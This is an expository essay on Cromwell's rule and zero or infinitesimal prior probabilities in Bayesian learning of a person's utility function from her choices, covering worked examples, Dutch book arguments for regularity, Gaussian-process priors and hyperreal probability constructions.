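# Cromwell's rule and infinitesimal probabilities in priors over utility functions

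## Learning a utility function from choices, and why a zero prior is final

Under Cromwell's rule, no hypothesis should have a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles whether it is true. The statistician Dennis Lindley, who named the rule, suggested in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980) that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable". The rule is particularly relevant to value learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from her choices and then acts on her behalf. A machine that does this by Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis about what she wants and revises those probabilities as she chooses. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever she does, even if it is true.

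It is easy to give each of three hypotheses a positive probability. With uncountably many hypotheses, this is impossible using real-valued probabilities, so some philosophers have turned to infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. Three hypotheses are still enough to show the effect of a zero prior.

### Three outcomes and a lottery

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Decision theorists usually want these numbers to predict her choices under risk as well, so they value a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

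Suppose a person likes outcome A best and outcome C least, with B somewhere in between. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are conventions, so we can set the utility of A to 1 and the utility of C to 0. The utility of B is then a number θ between 0 and 1. She knows θ, or at least acts on it, and the machine has to infer it from her choices. The machine offers her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability q and C otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, so she prefers B exactly when θ is greater than q. Each choice she makes is therefore evidence about whether θ is above or below q.

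People make mistakes when they choose, so the machine also needs an error model. In this example, she picks the option she prefers 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time, independently for each choice. This model is crude because the 10% covers every kind of apparent error. Real people err more often when two options are close, and some apparent errors are not mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that someone forced to choose between two things she cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and will look irrational to a machine that assumes she can always rank them.

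The set-up is a toy version of an assistance game. According to Benavoli and colleagues, the machine's only objective in such a game is to realise the person's preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and her behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Developers of language models do something similar on a large scale when they ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model on the replies. Bayesian inference represents the machine's initial uncertainty as a probability for each candidate utility function, and problems can arise when one of those probabilities is zero.

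### Seven choices of B

Suppose the machine considers three candidate values for θ, namely 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Before it sees any choices, it assigns each candidate a probability, called a prior. Lindley explains such probabilities by comparing two gambles. One gives a prize if a ball drawn from an urn is white, and the other gives the same prize if a hypothesis is true. If the gambles are equally attractive, the probability of the hypothesis is the proportion of white balls in the urn. A prior of one in a million for θ = 0.8 therefore corresponds to one white ball in an urn of a million.

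Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after the evidence. Writing D for the choices observed:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / [sum over all candidates θ′ of P(D | θ′) × P(θ′)]

The factor P(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of those choices if θ is the true value. The sum in the denominator is the same for every candidate and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose q is now fixed at 0.6 and she picks B seven times in a row. If θ is 0.8, she prefers B, and each pick had a probability of 0.9. If θ is 0.2 or 0.5, she prefers the lottery, and each pick was a slip with a probability of 0.1. Each pick therefore multiplies the odds that θ is 0.8 rather than either other value by 9, and seven picks multiply them by 9⁷, or 4,782,969. Prior odds of about one to a million become roughly 4.8 to 1, a probability of about 0.83.

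| Choices of B in a row | P(θ = 0.8), prior one in a million | P(θ = 0.8), prior zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0 |

The change affects which option the machine would choose for her. Suppose 0.2 and 0.5 share the rest of the probability equally. They continue to do so because, at q = 0.6, both values give the same likelihood to each of her choices. To separate them, the machine would have to offer a lottery with q between 0.2 and 0.5. After six choices, the machine's average estimate of θ is about 0.51, so if it had to choose for her, it would still give her the lottery, worth 0.6. After the seventh, the estimate is about 0.72, and it would give her B. A machine that starts with zero probability on 0.8 and a half on each of the other values still has those probabilities after all seven choices.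 Its average estimate of θ is 0.35, so it keeps choosing the lottery for her. If her θ really is 0.8, she gets 0.2 less utility each time.

### Why the zero never moves

The right-hand column of the table needs no arithmetic, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and anything multiplied by zero is zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point with odds: 0 : 1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still 0 : 1. A prior of 1 causes the same problem because it leaves zero for every rival. A candidate with a positive prior keeps a positive posterior as long as its likelihood is also positive. It follows that someone who wants to be able to learn that a hypothesis is true must not give it a prior of zero, which is Cromwell's rule.

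In this example, the prior on 0.8 can be surprisingly small. Each choice of B multiplies the odds on 0.8 by nine, so the number of choices needed grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks. From a prior of one in a million, seven choices take the candidate past even odds. It takes thirteen from one in a trillion and 105 from one in 10¹⁰⁰, but no number of choices is enough if the prior is zero.

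Zeros can also come from the likelihood. If the error model had made her infallible, a single choice of B would have given 0.2 and 0.5 a likelihood of zero and ruled them out permanently. With 0.8 already at zero, every term in the sum would be zero, and the posterior would be undefined because Bayes' theorem would give 0 divided by 0. Allowing for slips prevents this, but it also lets the machine that rules out 0.8 attribute all seven choices to slips. Under its own model, that run of slips had a probability of one in ten million. This figure might well alarm a designer, but it appears in the calculation only as the denominator, which the machine discards after dividing by it.

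Changing the definition of conditional probability does not help here. In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang notes that the philosopher Alan Hájek takes conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, and that on such a view conditioning can sometimes lower a probability of 1. But theories of this kind agree with the ratio whenever the evidence had a positive prior probability, as it did here, at one in ten million. To bring 0.8 back, somebody has to rewrite the prior, a step outside the theorem that experimenters with misspecified priors have had to consider.

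In practice, designers rarely assign a hypothesis zero probability explicitly. They leave it off the list, which has the same effect. Lindley imagined a scientist whose list of quantities included everything, known and unknown. Such a scientist would never need to rethink, because they could use Bayes' rule to update on each discovery. He added that this is rarely practical.

### The letter of 1650 and the exception for logic

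The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who was camped with his army outside Edinburgh in the summer of 1650 and trying to persuade the Church of Scotland to stop supporting the return of Charles II. In *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*, dated 3 August, he pleaded with the Scots to "think it possible you may be mistaken". According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, he meant that they might be wrong to assume the Word of God was driving their actions. In his textbook *Making Decisions*, Lindley advised giving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

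According to Understanding Uncertainty, Lindley's rule exempts whatever logic can demonstrate to be true or false. In the example, the machine can safely give probability zero to θ = 1.3, because A is the best outcome and has utility 1, so no outcome can have a higher utility. But that A is her favourite is a contingent fact about her, which the example stipulates. A designer who took it for granted about a real person would be breaking Cromwell's rule, and the machine would keep giving probability zero to her liking B more than A, however many choices she made between B and the lottery.

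Crocker argues in *For Bayes* that Lindley was wrong to make the exemption, because for beings who are not omniscient, not even simple logic or mathematics is certain in the demanding sense that Bayesians need. The objection has some merit, since a machine can have a faulty proof or a bug in its arithmetic. Taken literally, however, the rule without the exemption does not fit the probability calculus. One of Lindley's basic rules is that a proposition has probability 1 given itself, and the addition rule fails if "θ is 0.8 or it is not" gets anything less than 1. A reasoner who doubts logic needs a different calculus. For learning what somebody wants, the version restricted to contingent hypotheses is strong enough.

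Cromwell's rule depends on what "possible" means, and Tang finds at least four senses in the literature: logically possible, metaphysically possible, compatible with what one knows, and compatible with what one believes. The last sense can make the rule trivial. If a hypothesis counts as possible only when it is compatible with everything to which the machine gives probability 1, then a machine that gives probability 1 to "θ is not 0.8" doesn't break the rule by ruling out 0.8, because 0.8 no longer counts as possible. A designer should use a sense of "possible" that does not depend on the machine's probabilities. The choice between the logical and metaphysical senses hardly matters for a utility function that somebody might have.

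### The bet that can lose and cannot win

Philosophers have an older argument for the same advice that doesn't involve learning. They call a set of probabilities regular if every possible hypothesis has a probability above zero. Abner Shimony used betting to argue for regularity in *Coherence and the axioms of confirmation* (1955), where he considered strengthening the usual axioms so that a hypothesis has probability 1 on some evidence only if the evidence logically implies it.

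The argument needs a link between belief and bets, which *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) states as follows: if your probability for a proposition is p, you may pay p times S pounds for a bet that returns S pounds if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. S can be any number, and a negative S means that you are selling the bet. Suppose the machine gives zero probability to θ = 0.8. It may then sell, for nothing, a promise to pay £100 if θ turns out to be 0.8. If θ is 0.2 or 0.5, no money changes hands, but if θ is 0.8, the machine loses £100. If it refused to sell, it would lose nothing whatever θ is, so selling is what decision theorists call a weakly dominated act, meaning that it is sometimes worse than the alternative and never better. The machine may also give away a promise to pay £1 million on the same terms. With a prior of one in a million, it would ask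 at least £1 for that larger promise, which gives it a small possible gain to set against the possible loss.

The argument also works without money. The same machine would agree, for nothing in return, to permanently give up its ability to give her B when the alternative is the lottery with q = 0.6, because it believes it would never use that ability.

Shimony called immunity to bets of this kind coherence, John Kemeny called it strict fairness, and others by 1968 called it strict coherence, according to Ian Hacking's *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence*, published that year. Tang credits Shimony with the argument that strict coherence requires regularity, and Kemeny with the converse. Kemeny's paper, *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, also appeared in 1955, and in it he described the extra axiom as highly controversial. The converse is easy to prove for finitely many possibilities.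 A bet at the machine's own price has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite collection of such bets. If the collection could lose in some case and win in none, and every case had positive probability, its expected gain would be negative, which is a contradiction.

A machine can run into this trouble without explicitly assigning a zero. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to "θ is more than 0.3" and also 0.5 to "θ is 0.5", and has never been asked about 0.8. It will sell a £10 bet on the first for £5 and buy a £10 bet on the second for £5. If θ is 0.2, neither bet pays. If θ is 0.5, the two payments cancel. If θ is 0.8, the machine pays out £10 and collects nothing. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* proves that such a combination of bets exists whenever no regular set of probabilities agrees with the ones a person holds. The proof is geometrical. Priors over three candidates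 form a triangle in which each corner represents certainty in one candidate, and a prior that gives some candidate zero lies on an edge. An arrow at right angles to that edge, pointing out of the triangle, gives the stakes for the losing bets. Updating by Bayes' theorem can move such a prior along its edge but never into the interior.

This argument establishes less than the better-known Dutch book argument for the axioms of probability, in which the bettor loses money whatever happens. Here the loss is only possible, and the machine assigns that possibility probability zero. The zero prior also doesn't force the machine to sell the bet, since it is indifferent between selling and refusing. If a designer added a tie-breaking rule against weakly dominated acts, the machine would refuse every bet of this sort, but it still couldn't learn that θ is 0.8. This seems to me revealing for value learning,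 because the rule removes the symptom that Shimony identified but still leaves the person with her lottery.

Deriving rules of belief from betting losses is also open to a more general objection. Christensen (1996) reports that many people have found this step a non sequitur even when the loss is certain, and a merely possible loss is a weaker premise. Tang finds a more specific gap. The argument requires that a person could hold the belief, make the bet and be wrong, which is impossible for some contingent propositions. For example, I can't lose a bet on my own existence, although I might not have existed. Tang therefore proposes the weaker requirement that a person give a proposition probability 1 only if they could not do so and be mistaken. This still forbids a value learner from being certain that θ is not 0.8, because the machine's certainty would not make that true.

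Even where the betting argument succeeds, it doesn't determine how large a nonzero prior should be. Priors of 0.3 and of one in 10¹⁰⁰ are equally regular, but a person who has to make 105 consistent choices before the machine gives her utility function much weight may not care that its prior was above zero. The argument also covers only finite collections of bets. Shimony acknowledged a difficulty in extending his notion of coherence to infinite sets, and Tang describes the standard hard case, in which an infinitely fine dart is equally likely to land on any point of a board. With real-valued probabilities, each point must get zero, yet the dart will land on one of them. The machine faces the same kind of problem if θ can be any number between 0 and 1 instead of one of three values.

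## Which utility functions an ordinary prior can keep above zero

An ordinary prior, whose probabilities are real numbers, can give a positive probability to every hypothesis on a finite list, or on an infinite list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It cannot do this for every value of θ between 0 and 1. The effect on a value learner depends on what the hypotheses with zero probability predict about the person's choices.

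### What counts as one hypothesis

A utility function is a contingent hypothesis if it describes preferences that the person might or might not have. *An exposition of possibility and probability* (O'Neill, 2022) defines possibility without using probabilities. Something is possible for somebody if they do not know it to be false. By that definition, the list should include every utility function that the designer's knowledge of the person does not rule out.

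A prior can list the same hypothesis twice, because some utility functions that look different are equivalent. Suppose one function gives A, B and C the values 30, 26 and 10. Subtracting 10 and dividing by 20 turns these into 1, 0.8 and 0, which is the hypothesis that θ is 0.8. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, the expected utility of every lottery changes in the same way, and every comparison between lotteries stays the same. No choice she could make would therefore tell the two functions apart.

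If she never chooses between lotteries, many more utility functions become indistinguishable. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, point out that any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same ranking of options. With sure outcomes only, θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 both mean that she likes A more than B and B more than C. Three outcomes allow 13 rankings: six without ties, six with one tie, and one in which she is indifferent between all three. Ten outcomes allow 102,247,563. Because that number is finite, a prior of about one in a hundred million on each ranking would satisfy Cromwell's rule. Lotteries make the number of distinguishable utility functions infinite, because they reveal how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, and that strength can vary continuously.

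### Lists that a designer can number

The probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so the hypotheses on an infinite list can each have a positive probability. But the hundredth would get less than one part in 10³⁰. The probabilities fall more slowly if the nth hypothesis gets 1/(n(n + 1)), and they still add up to 1. If the designer lists the fractions between 0 and 1 by denominator (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on), then 4/5 comes ninth, and θ = 0.8 gets a prior of 1/90. The millionth fraction gets about one in a trillion. Thirteen choices could overcome that prior if each favoured the fraction by nine to one.

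Fractions leave out values such as 1/√2, but a designer can include every computable utility function, meaning every function for which some program gives the value of any outcome to as many decimal places as one likes. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so a designer can number them. The usual prior weights each function in proportion to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest program. These weights have a finite total if the programming language is one in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Fair coin flips then produce a particular program of length L with probability 2^(−L), and no sequence of flips can begin with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Dividing the weights by their total gives a proper prior.

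Each extra bit of program length halves the prior. Suppose a function's shortest program is 1,000 bits longer than a rival's. If each choice favors the longer function by nine to one, it takes about 316 more choices for the two to become equally probable. The lengths also depend on the programming language. *PSA*, a blog post on how to weight all possible worlds, lists this as a drawback of simplicity priors, since the choice of universal Turing machine (in effect, the language) is arbitrary. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, the size of a translator, so no computable function's prior falls to zero. But a long translator can add many bits to a function's program, and the person would then have to make more choices to offset them.

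A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute this prior. To be sure that a program is the shortest for its function, the designer would have to know what every shorter program does, including those that run forever, and no algorithm can identify those in general. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a related problem with Ray Solomonoff's universal mixture, which combines predictions from all programs of a certain kind. A computer can approximate the mixture from below, but no algorithm determines which of the programs compute proper probability distributions, so the mixture has to include defective ones. Those programs predict sequences rather than represent preferences, but a designer who listed programs for utility functions would be equally unable to filter out those that never return a value for some outcome. The list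 of fractions avoids this problem by covering fewer utility functions.

An ordinary prior cannot give every entry on an infinite list the same probability. If each entry had the same positive probability p, more than 1/p of them would have a total probability above 1. If each had probability zero, the total would be zero under countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive hypotheses add up to the probability that one of them is true. Some theorists give up that rule, which makes an equal distribution possible, but every entry still gets probability zero.

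### Why no ordinary prior covers a continuum

For any positive whole number n, at most n hypotheses can have a probability of 1/n or more, because the probabilities of n + 1 such hypotheses would add up to more than 1. For example, at most ten hypotheses can have a probability of at least 0.1. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some n, so going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on reaches every hypothesis with a positive probability, and each step adds only finitely many. A designer could therefore number all the hypotheses that have positive probabilities.

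Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list contains every real number between 0 and 1, so any prior the designer chooses gives zero probability to uncountably many values of θ. O'Neill proves the same result by sorting hypotheses into bands by probability (between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on) and then applying countable additivity to a band with infinitely many members. The proof above adds only finitely many probabilities at a time, so a designer cannot avoid this result by giving up countable additivity.

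The designer still decides which values of θ get positive probability. A prior on the fractions gives positive probability to 0.8 and zero to 1/√2, and a prior on a different list could do the reverse. A uniform prior on θ, which gives each interval a probability equal to its length, gives zero to both.

### Positive regions instead of positive points

Statisticians usually settle for full support, which requires every open neighbourhood of hypotheses to have positive probability, even if single points have none. The uniform prior has full support. For example, it gives probability 0.02 to θ lying between 0.79 and 0.81. The prior on the fractions also has full support, because every interval contains a fraction.

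This is enough for most learning. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the machine starts from the uniform prior. She picks B twice when the alternative is the lottery with q = 0.6. The prior odds that θ is above 0.6 are 0.4 to 0.6, and each pick multiplies them by nine, which gives 54 to 1. The two picks don't distinguish 0.8 from 0.7 or 0.9, since all three values predict them equally well. Each new value of q would divide the range at one more point. Unless one of those points is exactly 0.8, any finite number of questions leaves an interval around 0.8 in which every value has the same likelihood. The evidence can favour that interval, which had a positive prior, but it can't favour 0.8 over the other values in it.

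The person loses little by this. When the machine chooses between B and a lottery for her, it compares q with its average estimate of θ. If θ is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.79, the machine errs only when q lies between the two, and each such mistake lowers her expected utility by less than 0.01.

The same holds when the unknown is a whole curve. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A covariance function, called the kernel, determines how strongly the utilities of two options are correlated, and it usually makes similar options have similar utilities. Such priors are still used. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) places one on the utility of a treatment's combined outcomes. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the method with Alice, an imaginary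 person whose utility for room temperature has three peaks, one each for exercising, working and relaxing. Her exact curve has a prior probability of zero. After 19 comparisons between whole-number temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees, the model did not clearly favor either 18 or 20 degrees. After 40, it gave a probability close to 1 to her preferring 20, although she had never compared the two.

O'Neill defends these zeros in general. If the machine assumes that θ is not exactly 0.8, none of its other probabilities change, so O'Neill considers that single value irrelevant to rational decisions. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) mentions another common response, reading a probability of zero as "very unlikely" instead of "impossible", but this doesn't change the arithmetic. O'Neill's argument is better, but it concerns only the machine's current probabilities and doesn't cover evidence that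 a single point predicts much better than any of its neighbours.

### Exact ties and ignored features

Suppose A is a new phone, B is an older model in blue, and C is the same older model in grey. The person doesn't care about colour, so B is exactly as good as C, and θ is 0. If she is asked to choose between B and C, she picks at random.

The error model from the seven-choice example predicts that she will pick blue 90% of the time if θ is above 0, however small, and half the time if θ = 0. Suppose she makes twenty choices and picks each colour ten times. That sequence is about 27,000 times more likely if θ = 0 than if θ has any other value. But the uniform prior gives θ = 0 probability zero, so its posterior probability is also zero. All the other values have the same likelihood, so the posterior is still uniform, with mean 0.5. The machine will therefore give her the blue phone rather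 than a 40% chance of the new one, which lowers her expected utility by 0.4.

Much of the problem comes from the error model, which jumps from 90% to 50% when a preference disappears. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a smoother model called the probit, in which the probability of a correct choice is Φ(d/σ). Here d is the difference in utility, σ sets how fine a difference she can discern, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as d grows. With σ = 0.1, very small values of θ predict almost the same even split as θ = 0. Starting from the uniform prior, the same twenty choices therefore bring the estimate down to about 0.02. The point θ = 0 still has probability zero, but the posterior probability can concentrate on the values near it.

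Even a small remaining error can matter if the machine can multiply it. Suppose she is also indifferent to storage, but the machine estimates that each gigabyte is worth 0.001 to her. If it treats her utility as proportional to storage, it will choose to give her 2,000 extra gigabytes rather than the new phone. More data would reduce the estimate, but under a continuous prior, the probability that the true value is exactly zero always remains zero.

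Under a Gaussian-process prior, the difference between the utilities of two distinct options has a normal distribution, so an exact tie has probability zero. Of the 13 possible rankings of three outcomes, such a prior gives all its probability to the six without ties. With ten outcomes, it rules out about 96% of the rankings. Benavoli and Azzimonti consider a person who reports that each of two options is at least as good as the other. If her reports contain no noise, the two utilities must be equal. The prior gave that probability zero, so the posterior is undefined.

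Researchers have sometimes avoided the problem by assuming that ties don't occur. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) rules out ties between distinct options. In a 2025 paper on AI safety, which derives results about when a machine will defer to a person, Benavoli and colleagues put a Gaussian-process prior on the person's utilities and at first assume that no two acts have equal utility, to avoid trouble with zero probabilities when they calculate the posterior. The assumption is reasonable for options that differ in many ways the person cares about, but for two phones that differ only in colour, it implies that she cares about colour.

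Both that paper and the tutorial relax the assumption with a threshold, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. The person notices a difference only if the two utilities are more than δ apart, so a report of no noticeable difference now corresponds to a band of values with positive probability. If the prior gives the difference a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0.025 gives the band a probability of about 0.02. Benavoli and Azzimonti apply a threshold of that size to Alice's 19 temperature comparisons, and two of them, 15 against 19 degrees and 19 against 21, become reports of no noticeable difference. Such reports are weaker than indifference. If 15 degrees were exactly as good as 19, and 19 as good as 21, then 15 would be as good as 21. But differences too small to notice can add up to one that she does notice. The machine can therefore learn that she cannot tell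 two options apart while still giving probability zero to their being equally good.

### Giving the important points their own probability

The usual fix is to mix a continuous prior with a point mass, which is a positive probability placed on a single value. Suppose the designer gives θ = 0 a prior probability of 0.01 and spreads the other 0.99 uniformly between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens under the original 90% error model if the person keeps splitting her choices evenly between blue and grey.

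| Choices between B and C | P(θ = 0), uniform prior | P(θ = 0), with point mass | Estimate of θ, uniform prior | Estimate of θ, with point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

After eight choices, the machine with the point mass would already choose a 40% chance of the new phone over the blue one. Including the extra hypothesis also does little harm if it is false. If she does prefer blue and picks it nine times out of ten, the probability of θ = 0 falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003.

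The repair only partly solves the storage problem. With a point mass on "storage is worth nothing to her", the machine's average estimate of a gigabyte's value shrinks as that hypothesis gains probability, but it normally stays slightly above or below zero. A large enough quantity of storage could still outweigh something she wants. Preventing this requires a limit on how far the machine extrapolates, which depends on the utility functions on the list as well as their probabilities.

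A designer can make the same repair to a Gaussian process. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a kernel with a separate lengthscale for each feature, where a long lengthscale means that utility changes slowly as the feature changes. If the prior variance of each utility is 1 and two options differ by 1 in a single feature with a lengthscale of 10, the standard deviation of the difference in their utilities is about 0.1. A lengthscale of 100 reduces it to about 0.01, but no finite lengthscale makes it zero. To let the machine learn that a person ignores colour, the designer has to add a second Gaussian process that leaves colour out, and give both processes positive prior probability.

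The number of such additions grows quickly but stays finite. With 20 features, she could be ignoring any of 1,048,576 combinations, including the empty one. Ten options can be divided into groups of equally good ones in 115,975 ways. A designer could set aside a tenth of the prior for these special cases and divide it among them. The designer would have to think of the cases in advance, whereas a reserve hypothesis is meant to cover those nobody foresaw.

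### What ordinary priors leave out

Point masses can cover any countable list, so a designer willing to accept an uncomputable prior could give one to every computable θ. That would include 0.8, 1/√2 and any other value that can be specified exactly. By the counting argument, it would still leave out uncountably many values. Infinitesimals could give these values positive probabilities too, although the practical gain is hard to see. The machine cannot use her noisy choices to distinguish such a value from nearby computable ones, except perhaps when she faces an exact tie. To create a tie between B and a lottery, the machine would have to set q equal to θ, and it cannot specify that lottery if no program can compute θ. The case for including these values rests on applying Cromwell's rule without exceptions.

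Infinitesimals can also give every utility function the same probability, which ordinary priors cannot do even on a countably infinite list. Suppose the machine's only information is that the person wants exactly n books on her shelf, for some positive whole number n, and the designer sees no reason to favour any n over another. If the prior is 1/(n(n + 1)), the first 99 numbers get 99% of the probability, and the infinitely many others share the remaining 1%. Under any ordinary prior, some finite set of numbers gets at least 99%. The difficulty arises only if the designer sets no maximum. A real shelf has a limited length, and with a maximum of a million books, the designer could give each number a probability of one in a million.

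*Surreal Decisions* (2021) gives a theorem that if there are uncountably many possibilities, or infinitely many equally likely ones, they can all have positive probability only if the probabilities come from a non-Archimedean number system, which contains infinitely small numbers. According to *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), theorists who build such probabilities typically use the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers. The counting argument doesn't apply to hyperreal probabilities, because it requires every positive probability to be at least 1/n for some whole number n, and infinitesimal probabilities are smaller than that for every n.

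## Building a prior with infinitesimal probabilities

The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms argued for infinitesimal probabilities in 1980. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis required reasonable starting beliefs to be regular because zeros block learning. He answered the objection that there are too many possible worlds for this by saying that probabilities need not be real numbers. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) note that Lewis wanted infinitesimals for objective chances as well as for degrees of belief. They also credit Skyrms with noticing, in an appendix to *Causal Necessity*, a trade-off between regularity and other attractive properties, such as a set keeping its probability when every member shifts by the same amount.

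Later authors have mostly applied infinitesimal probabilities to lotteries, coin tosses, conditional sentences and games. The 2025 paper on AI safety by Benavoli and colleagues uses non-Archimedean numbers for the utilities themselves, but its prior over utilities is a Gaussian process. The works that develop the constructions below do not propose them as priors over a person's utility function, so applying them to θ and to the bookshelf is an extrapolation.

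### Infinitesimals from sequences

An infinite sequence of real numbers can stand for a single hyperreal number. The sequence 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and so on stands for the ordinary number 0.8, while 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on stands for an infinitesimal, ε. Arithmetic works term by term, so 1/ε is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which is infinitely large.

This arithmetic also needs a rule for when two sequences stand for the same number. Multiplying 1, 0, 1, 0, … by 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives zero at every position, although neither sequence is zero throughout. In a usable number system, a product is zero only if one of its factors is. Mathematicians therefore treat two sequences as equal if they agree at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter is a list of the sets that count as large, and the kind needed here meets four conditions:

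- No finite set is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- Of any set of positions and its complement, exactly one is large.

By the last condition, either the set of odd positions or the set of even positions is large. If the odd set is large, the first of the two sequences equals 1 and the second equals 0.

One hyperreal is smaller than another if its terms are smaller at a large set of positions. Every term of ε after the first hundred is smaller than 1/100. The positions of these terms form a large set because only finitely many positions are left out, so ε is less than 1/100. The same argument works for every 1/n, yet ε is greater than zero because all its terms are. The axiom of choice guarantees that such ultrafilters exist but doesn't specify one, so a designer has to accept some arbitrariness in the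 choice.

By the transfer principle, a first-order statement is true of the hyperreals exactly when it is true of the reals. A first-order statement can be about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers. "Every number except zero has a reciprocal" is first-order, so it transfers, as do the laws of addition, multiplication and division that Bayes' theorem depends on. "Every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound" is about all sets, and it is false of the hyperreals. The infinitesimals are all below 1 but have no least upper bound, because doubling a positive infinitesimal gives a larger one, and halving an upper bound that isn't infinitesimal gives a smaller upper bound.

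Each finite hyperreal x is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part and written st(x). For example, st(0.3 + 5ε) = 0.3 and st(ε) = 0. Taking standard parts turns an infinitesimal prior back into an ordinary one, but the designer should calculate any ratios of probabilities first. If two hypotheses have probabilities ε and 2ε, the ratio of the first to the second is 1/2, but taking standard parts before dividing would give 0/0, which is undefined.

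### A hyperfinite set containing every θ

A sequence of finite sets can represent a hyperfinite set in the same way, and the sequence of their sizes represents the hyperfinite set's size, N. By transfer, a hyperfinite set behaves like a finite one even when N is infinite. For instance, it has a smallest member, and a designer can spread probability evenly over it by giving each member probability 1/N.

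For the unknown θ, the hyperfinite set should contain every real number from 0 to 1. A sequence of finite sets cannot produce such a set, because its sets have only countably many members in total. The designer can instead replace the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on with all the finite sets of candidate values. A hyperreal is then a rule that assigns a real number to every finite set λ, and the ultrafilter specifies which collections of finite sets count as large. The ultrafilter also has to be "fine", meaning that for each θ, the finite sets that contain θ form a large collection.

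The rule that assigns each λ to itself represents a hyperfinite set, H. The value 0.8 is in H because the finite sets λ that contain it form a large collection, and the same is true of every other θ. The size of H, N, is the hyperreal represented by the rule that assigns each λ its number of members. N is infinite because, for any finite number of values of θ, the sets λ that contain all of them form a large collection. If each member of H has probability 1/N, every real θ has a positive probability.

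Most members of a finite set might lie between 0 and 0.1, so spreading probability evenly over H does not by itself make an interval's probability close to its length. But a designer can always add enough evenly spaced values to outnumber any cluster. For example, if a million evenly spaced values are added to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, about 2% of the resulting set lies between 0.79 and 0.81. If the ultrafilter counts suitable collections of well-spread sets as large, that interval has a probability infinitely close to 0.02, as under the uniform prior. Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg constructed a hyperfinite probability that matches ordinary length in this way in *Nonstandard Measure Theory* (1969), which Lewis cited.

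H also has members that are not real numbers. One is the hyperreal that assigns to each λ its second-largest member. It is less than 1 but greater than every real number below 1. As a value of θ, it would mean that the person prefers A to B by an infinitesimal amount. A designer who wants a prior only over real-valued utility functions doesn't need this hypothesis. Benci and colleagues object similarly to the theories of Peter Loeb and Edward Nelson, which describe lotteries on non-standard sets and so don't directly address a lottery on the ordinary whole or real numbers.

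### Fixing a probability by finite sets

Benci and colleagues keep the ordinary set of hypotheses and extend only the probabilities. Their theory, non-Archimedean probability, has five axioms:

- Every set of hypotheses has a probability, which belongs to an ordered field containing the real numbers. (An ordered field is a number system in which arithmetic and comparison follow the usual rules.)
- The empty set has probability zero, and every other set has a positive probability.
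- The set of all hypotheses has probability 1.
- If two sets have no members in common, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities.
- Conditional on any non-empty finite set λ, every set A has a real probability P(A | λ), and P(A) is the limit of these values as λ grows to take in all the hypotheses.

The first axiom gives probabilities to more sets than ordinary probability theory does. *Non-Archimedean Probability* points out that the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 leaves the probability of some sets undefined, even though it assigns a probability to each of their points.

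The designer begins by giving each θ a weight w(θ), which can be any positive real number. For a finite set λ, the conditional probabilities are then ordinary weighted proportions:

P(A | λ) = [sum of w(θ) over members of both A and λ] / [sum of w(θ) over members of λ]

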